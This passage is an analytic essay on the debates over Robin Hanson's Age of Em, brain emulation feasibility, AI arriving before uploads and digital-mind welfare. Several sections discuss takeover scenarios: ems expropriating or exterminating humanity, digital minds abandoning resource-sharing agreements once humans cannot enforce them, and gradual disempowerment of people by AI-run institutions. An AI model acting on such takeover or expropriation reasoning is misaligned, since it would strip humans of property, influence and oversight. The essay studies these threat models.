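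Caplan commented on 23 quotations and decided that Hanson was "only 80% wrong", although he admitted he didn't know quite how to score the exercise. Hanson replied in *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, setting aside four quotations that Caplan had misread, could not judge or disputed only over a word. Caplan had agreed with 7 of the remaining 19.

| Method of counting | Claims Caplan rejects | Share |
|---|---|---|
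| Caplan's overall impression of 23 quotations | Not counted | 80% |
| Hanson's count | 12 of 19 | 63% |
| Leaving out objections that assume robot-like ems | 6 of 19 | 31% |
| Also leaving out objections that assume ems own nothing | 4 of 19 | 21% |

The first three percentages are Caplan's and Hanson's own, and the last follows from Hanson's list. None of them measures accuracy. Hanson had asked for a comparison with what most academics believe, but Caplan cited no research and judged each claim by his own expectations. He also passed three claims as "very vague, but ok", which is weak support for a forecast. The sample is also small. Even if the 19 claims were independent, 12 rejections would be compatible with a rejection rate of about 40% to 80% for similar claims in those chapters.

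Eight of Caplan's 12 objections disappear if ems are free and have ordinary personalities, so the two men disagree mostly about docility. Hanson was therefore wrong to think that docility mattered little to his book, at least in these chapters. If Caplan thought the rest of the reasoning would fail even on Hanson's assumptions, he was also wrong.

### The Soho Forum debate

On 17 October 2016, Hanson and Caplan debated in New York whether "Robots will eventually dominate the world and eliminate human abilities to earn wages," with Hanson for the resolution and Caplan against it (Soho Forum, 2016). In *What Will Happen When the Robots Take Over?*, the columnist Lenore Skenazy (2016) describes their argument about whom employers would copy. Hanson thought employers would want the most brilliant workers, however ruthless. Caplan asked why people would copy anyone who might want to kill them,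 when they had already bred friendly dogs from wolves. He also doubted that many would volunteer for a scan that killed them. Hanson expected this reluctance to fade once people had met ems who talked and acted like people they had known. The debate changed as many minds in one direction as in the other.

Caplan worried less about the docile ems he expected than about Hanson's ambitious ones. In his book, Hanson hopes that ems would treat ordinary humans as people now treat retirees. Nobody kills retirees for their savings, partly because this would threaten the laws and financial systems that everyone relies on. Caplan had replied in June that ems would live through millennia in one human year. He calculated that if each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of seizing humanity's property, the chance over the year would be around 40%.

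The sum is correct for about 100 generations. But at Hanson's typical rate of 1,000 times human speed, ems experience only 1,000 years per calendar year, and the result depends on how long a generation lasts.

| Length of an em generation | Generations in one human year | Chance of expropriation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 100 | 39% |
| 25 years | 40 | 18% |
| 83 years (a full career) | 12 | 6% |

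Caplan chose the 0.5% as an illustration, and his calculation assumes that the danger stays the same in every generation. His point about speed is still sound, because an arrangement that looks stable to ems for centuries could collapse within months of human time. Hanson did not dispute the arithmetic. He said he had offered "a reasonable hope", not a guarantee, and could say little about what would happen after the em era. Caplan (2016) later reported that Hanson had admitted to a 30% chance that ems would exterminate humanity within a year. Hanson commented that he had meant at most 30%.

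### How much of a human mind pays for itself

Alexander and Caplan would have to show that removing a human trait makes workers better at the jobs ems would actually do. Evidence that stimulants help people concentrate is not enough, because people who concentrate more may have fewer ideas or friends. They would also have to show that fear improves complex work when nobody can quit, even after subtracting the losses from sabotage and supervision. Hanson would have to show that curiosity, friendship and a wandering mind add enough output to justify the computing time they use, in hour-long tasks as well as long careers. This would have to remain true after researchers had tried thousands of tweaks on identical copies, because one profitable tweak could spread through a whole trade.

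They would also have to say how long the advantage lasts. Hanson expects the em era to last a year or two. If human minds stopped being the best workers after that, Alexander could be right about what follows even if Hanson is right about the whole era.

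## 2017 to 2026: whether the argument survives if AI comes before uploads

Hanson assumes in his article and his book that people will be able to copy brains before anyone can build AI that does all the work people do. If AI comes first, employers will have little reason to scan workers' brains, and the upload economy he describes may never begin. By 2026 this was the more likely order. Hanson's argument about wages mostly still holds if AI comes first, but his argument that the workers would have good lives doesn't, because it relies on their having human minds.

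### Flies, mice and people

Researchers have complete wiring maps only for small animals. In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems ran a model of a fruit fly's brain in a simulated body. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the model has 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections, and the simulated fly walks, turns and grooms its antennae. But it can't form memories, because the model has no rules for changing its connections with experience. Even a spur, an em that lasts about an hour, would need to remember what it did ten minutes ago to follow its own work.

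A newer map, of a male fly, also covers the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. After its release, enthusiasts posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), Patrick Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code he could find. In most of them, the brain model did not turn sensation into movement by itself. One fly had learned a single track of the music game Beat Saber and could not play others. Mineault stressed that "we have not uploaded flies".

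A wiring map records how many connections link two neurons, but not how strong or fast they are. The simplest workaround, according to Mineault, is to give every neuron the same properties and set the strength of each link by multiplying its number of connections by a single constant, found by trial and error. Zanichelli and colleagues report that whole-brain fly models have predicted neural responses involved in feeding and grooming. Flies are a favourable case, though, because their brains are wired much alike and the wiring drives most of what they do. A lawyer's skills are mostly learned, so a model of her brain would need more of the details that a map leaves out.

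Researchers have densely mapped one cubic millimetre of mouse brain, about 0.2% of the whole. They have also mapped a human sample of the same size, which is less than a millionth of a brain, but people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and checking the results by hand another $7–21 billion. Better software has since cut the cost of checking to about that of imaging. But by Zanichelli and colleagues' figures, a human brain would produce 2,000 to 2,800 times as much data as a mouse's, so at the same prices the imaging alone would cost $400–840 billion. Investors might recover even that from billions of copies, but they would first have to be sure that the copy would work.

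They could not be sure of this from the map alone. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect recording whole mammalian brains to remain extremely difficult. Researchers would therefore have to learn how structure determines activity in small animals, then apply those rules to larger brains. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* says human brain emulation is "likely a few decades away".

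AI might shorten the wait for uploads, since it already does much of the work of tracing neurons. But an AI that could finish decades of neuroscience in a few years could probably do most other jobs too, so uploads would still come second. Some people would prefer uploads to come first. *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* suggests that a digital human might be a good solution to the problem of making AI do what people want.

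### Workers nobody had to scan

AI companies can run as many copies of a trained model as their hardware allows. By 2026, such copies were writing most of the code at the leading companies and doing a growing share of their research, though people still guided much of the work. Like the copies of Hanson's contract lawyer, each copy of a model starts with everything the original has learned.

Hanson's 1998 growth model applies to uploads and AIs alike, because it requires only machines that can replace people and keep getting cheaper. Economists have since worked out the conditions under which human wages would then fall, and Trammell and Korinek still conclude in their 2025 revision that wages could rise or fall.

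AI simplifies the part of the argument about workers. An upload has to accept its wage, so Hanson had to assume that a few capable people would agree to be copied for very low wages. An AI system's owner pays for hardware and energy and keeps whatever the system earns. If the system is reluctant to work, its developers can retrain it. The values limit, the point at which too few minds think another copy is worth making, therefore no longer restrains copying.

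If AI comes before uploads, Hanson also loses much of his evidence that the workers would be glad to exist. The lawyer's agreement is some evidence because she knows what her life is like and could refuse. An AI system that says it loves its job may say so only because its developers rewarded it for sounding cheerful.

| Claim about the workers | Why Hanson could expect it of uploads | What changes for AI systems |
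|---|---|---|
| They are conscious | A faithful copy of a conscious brain should be conscious too | Somebody would need another reason to think so |
| Poverty does them little harm | They keep human needs but escape hunger, cold and disease | They may have no needs, or needs that nobody recognises |
| They enjoy their work | Employers copy people who take to the work | Developers train for results, which may not require enjoyment |
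| They keep love, play and curiosity | Nobody can remove these without damaging the brain | Developers need not build them in |

The last row also weakens Hanson's reply to Alexander that removing parts of a human mind usually makes it a worse worker. That reply applies to minds that start out human, but an AI system can be useful without ever having had those parts.

Bostrom's outsourcers began as conscious people and lost their consciousness piece by piece. If AI comes first, an economy could end up with unconscious workers without anyone losing consciousness, because the workers may never have had it. Some of them might also be conscious without anyone knowing. If a trillion AI workers had a one in ten chance of being conscious, and would score 2 each if they were, their expected total would be 200 billion, compared with 80 billion for ten billion humans at 8 each. If the workers would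 score −1 instead, their expected total would be −100 billion, which would more than cancel the humans' total. Anyone who judges by the sum therefore has to take even a small chance of consciousness seriously, but also has to know whether the workers' lives would be good or bad.

### AIs as descendants

Hanson's own forecasts had become less specific by 2023. In a passage quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he expected AI to dominate the economy within the next few centuries, perhaps as brain emulations "but perhaps also in more alien forms". In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he argued that human-level AIs would be "literally our descendants", and that people who feared them were applying an instinct meant for strangers and rivals.

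Hanson's argument depends on defining genes broadly as whatever in people codes for their behaviour and their descendants' behaviour. He wrote that for at least ten thousand years, most human genes in this sense have been in culture, not DNA. Developers are now giving AIs a tendency to express and value things like laughter, friendship, music, law and liberty, and AIs will tend to pass these on to the AIs they help build. Hanson compared people who want to stop this to someone who forbids anyone to leave Earth because people in space might one day outnumber those who stayed.

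This extends his earlier comparison of ems with children a parent is thinking of disowning. But ems would be emulations of human brains, while AIs would be related to people only through what they had learned. *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024) rejects the argument about natural selection. Parents' instincts evolved to favour children who carry their DNA, and redefining "gene" is not enough to show that those instincts should cover software. AIs' ability to produce jokes also doesn't show that they value laughter.

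The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a longer reply in an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. He reads Hanson as claiming that AIs are no more likely than future humans to kill people or create a worthless future, and that fearing AIs more is therefore only prejudice. Hanson expects developers to train AIs to fit into the human economy, but Carlsmith thinks he infers too quickly from this that AIs will have values like ours. Carlsmith also doubts that laws would keep protecting humans if AIs held most of the hard power. One reader of the essay defended Hanson on this point, arguing that AIs might have no more reason to unite against humans than clever people have to unite against everyone else.

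Carlsmith is more interested in Hanson's other claim, that the values of future humans will become alien to us even without AI. Hanson holds that values have changed mainly through competition, chance and new conditions, and hardly at all through reasoning. Carlsmith answers that if Hanson is right, and our descendants' values would horrify us even after we fully understood them, people who care about the future have a reason to control it more rather than accept whatever comes.

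Hanson often asks whether we are glad that the ancient Greeks did not fix our values for us. Carlsmith objects that almost any being is glad of the process that gave it its values, including a being that wants as much suffering as possible. A better test is whether the Greeks, after reflection, would be glad they had not fixed our values. If somebody could have persuaded Aristotle that slavery was wrong, he would have been mistaken by his own standards to prevent its abolition. Hanson can't easily use this answer, because he denies that reasoning had much to do with such changes. Carlsmith's objection also applies to *The Age of Em*, where Hanson predicts that ems will think their own ways better than ours, since they would probably think so whatever their ways were. Carlsmith is still uneasy about controlling the values of future people, and thinks Hanson is right to notice the problem.

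### Whether joy is rare among possible minds

In September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Hanson replied in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025). By Hanson's summary, Yudkowsky and Soares hold that training tells you little about what an AI will want once it is powerful, and that few possible minds feel joy or embody anything of value. He objects that this reasoning would condemn every descendant changed by selection or training, including human ones. When some people answered that AI could change much faster, Hanson said he saw no reason to care about clock time rather than how much the beings concerned experience.

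The dispute about joy bears on the value of an AI economy. Yudkowsky and Soares think a machine could feel joy if people carefully designed it to. Hanson thinks joy is probably common among minds, but he gives no argument for this in the post. He could extend what he said to Alexander and argue that any mind that learns and makes plans will need something like pleasure. But the usefulness of pleasure in human brains is only weak evidence for a claim about all such minds, since evolution may have found one solution among many.

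In January 2026, readers of an online forum discussed whether one can predict what training produces. Falk Lieder thought the human taste for ice cream was predictable, because evolution gives animals rough detectors for useful things, and new things can set them off. Erich Grunewald objected, in essence, that this reasoning would not have led anyone to expect poetry, chess or monasteries. Another participant quoted the philosopher Maarten Boudry, who compares AIs to dogs. Breeders choose which dogs reproduce and have selected for friendliness, and AI companies likewise choose which models to develop and release.

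Boudry's comparison of AI development to animal breeding shows why competition need not favour ruthless minds, but it holds only while people control the copying and value friendliness above competing traits. It also leaves out how the animal or AI feels. A breeder can see whether a dog bites, and a company can see whether a chatbot insults its customers, but neither would be selecting for happiness unless it changed behaviour.

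### Poverty as a cure for cultural drift

Hanson's later writing is gloomier, mainly because of what he calls cultural drift. He thinks societies change their deepest norms quickly, for reasons that have little to do with whether the new norms help a society last. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, by someone who had interviewed him, sets out the reasoning. Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures have merged into one worldwide elite culture, leaving less variety to select from. Selection is also weak because cultures rarely die in conditions of wealth and peace. Hanson sees falling birth rates as the clearest symptom. He expects population to decline and innovation to stop within 50 to 100 years, after which groups with many children, such as the Amish, would slowly take over.

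The interviewer thought the step from population to innovation was the weakest. Hanson relies partly on a model by the economist Charles Jones, who says his results "are not a forecast". Hanson also acknowledges that more machines could make up for fewer people.

In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson considers whether ems or AIs would suffer from cultural drift. As in 1994, he expects their wages to fall to subsistence if the law allows it. They could then "succumb to poverty, disease, and war" as easily as people did a few centuries ago, so selection among their cultures would be much stronger. He counts this as a reason to prefer them. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he hopes people will let capitalism shape AI cultures in ways they would never accept for their own. This could fail if people loved AIs enough to protect them from the market, or feared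 them enough to tie them to human culture.

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson reassured readers that poor ems would never be hungry or ill. He now treats their poverty and vulnerability as part of the cure, because they help weed out cultures. One reader of the post asked whether minds in a virtual world couldn't easily prevent disease. If they can, they will suffer less, but disease will do less to weed out their cultures. Hanson's two positions are compatible if cultures can fail painlessly, for example because their members earn less and make fewer copies, but he doesn't show that such gentle selection would be strong enough.

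Another reader asked why anyone would want AI cultures to be more adaptive, when the obvious adaptation would be to cut humans out altogether. The reader also complained that Hanson uses "adaptive" for several different things: a culture spreading quickly, its members having many children, or an AI earning its owner a lot of money. A society can do well at one of these while failing at the others.

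Hanson also seems to mind the loss of his own values more than he did in 2016. He told his interviewer that truth-seeking, which he holds sacred, would very likely disappear as Malthusian pressure returned. The interviewer doubted this, since knowing the truth is useful, but also thought the argument was circular, because Hanson wants to save parts of his culture from natural selection while blaming the culture's troubles on its escape from it. In *The End of Culture*, Hanson wrote that one step towards a solution is for people to value adaptation more. A society that did this might last longer, but it would have to give up anything it valued that didn't help it last.

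### Minds that need little to be happy

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021) asks what people would owe to digital minds, including those that were never human. The philosopher Robert Nozick had imagined a "utility monster", a being that gets so much more pleasure from resources than anyone else that a utilitarian would have to give it everything. Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds could really be like this, and call such minds "super-beneficiaries".

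A digital mind could get much more welfare than a person from the same resources. It might think much faster or cost much less to keep. Its designers might give it pleasures stronger than any human ones, or let it stay delighted with things a person would soon get used to. It might also want only things that are cheap to provide. These advantages multiply, so if an hour of human life costs as much as 1,000 hours of a digital mind's experience, and each of those hours is twice as good, the same money buys 2,000 times as much welfare.

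Even minds no happier than people could have enormous claims as a group, because they could copy themselves quickly. Shulman and Bostrom take this argument directly from the upload debate, and conclude that a state would have to limit either the copying or the income and votes each copy could claim.

In "Sharing the World with Digital Minds", Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom suggest that humans could share the world with super-beneficiaries, digital minds that derive far more welfare from resources than humans do. Suppose the digital minds get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. Someone who judges outcomes by total welfare should find this about 99.99% as good as giving the digital minds everything. Humans might find it nearly as good as keeping everything, because a digital economy could be so large that 0.01% of it would make them far richer than they are now. If that economy were a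 million times the size of today's, the human share would be 100 times today's entire output.

Unlike Hanson's argument, Shulman and Bostrom's doesn't require the happiest workers to be the most productive, because somebody could make happy minds on purpose and pay for their upkeep. This makes their conclusion a proposal about what to build rather than a forecast of what competition would produce. Such minds would be a frill in Hanson's sense unless their happiness raised their output enough to cover its cost.

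Hendrycks (2026) warns in *Suicidal Compassion* that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a cosmos full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to bring it about. Caplan had a similar worry when Hanson rated a future with ems at 4.9 even if biological humans died out. The 99.99% division lets utilitarians avoid that choice, since leaving room for people would lose them only one part in 10,000. It works only if the digital minds, or whoever controls them, keep to the agreement once humans can no longer enforce it.

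### Institutions that can do without people

In 2025, a group of AI researchers made an argument about enforcement of this kind, which they called gradual disempowerment. The argument does not require any AI to rebel, or even to have feelings. They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well only because they needed people's participation. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and songs and ideas spread only if people pass them on. As machines get better at each of these roles, every firm or government has a reason to replace people with them, and any that refuses may fall behind its competitors.

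The incentive could weaken through taxes. Suppose a government collects 100 a year, 80 of it from wages. If its workers leave or go on strike, it can't pay its bills. After automation it collects 300, of which only 5 comes from wages. It could support every citizen in comfort, but it would lose less than 2% of its revenue if they all stopped working. Soldiers can also check rulers by refusing to fire on a crowd, but a government with robot soldiers would not need their consent.

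People could try to use one institution to correct another, such as by voting for laws that restrain firms. The researchers expect this to become harder because changes in one area affect the others. Firms that earn most of their money without human workers can pay for lobbying, and AI-made news and entertainment can influence what voters want. People might also willingly hand over decisions because machines make better ones.

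This argument resembles Bostrom's story of uploads who outsource their mental tasks until nothing of them is left, except that here a whole society does the outsourcing. It also resembles Alexander's ascended economy, though it starts with firms and governments that still serve people. It doesn't depend on Malthusian conditions, since people could lose their influence even if machines were few and well paid. It leaves open whether the resulting world would be valuable, because it is about what happens to humans.

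Hanson usually answers that humans could live on their investments, as retired people do now. Retired people produce little and still have a good deal of political power, so usefulness can't be the only thing that protects people. But they live among workers who staff the courts and the police and who expect to retire themselves. If machines did those jobs too, the institutions that protect owners' property would no longer depend on the owners. How long property remained secure would then depend partly on how those machines were built, which can't be worked out from an economic model of uploads with human motives.
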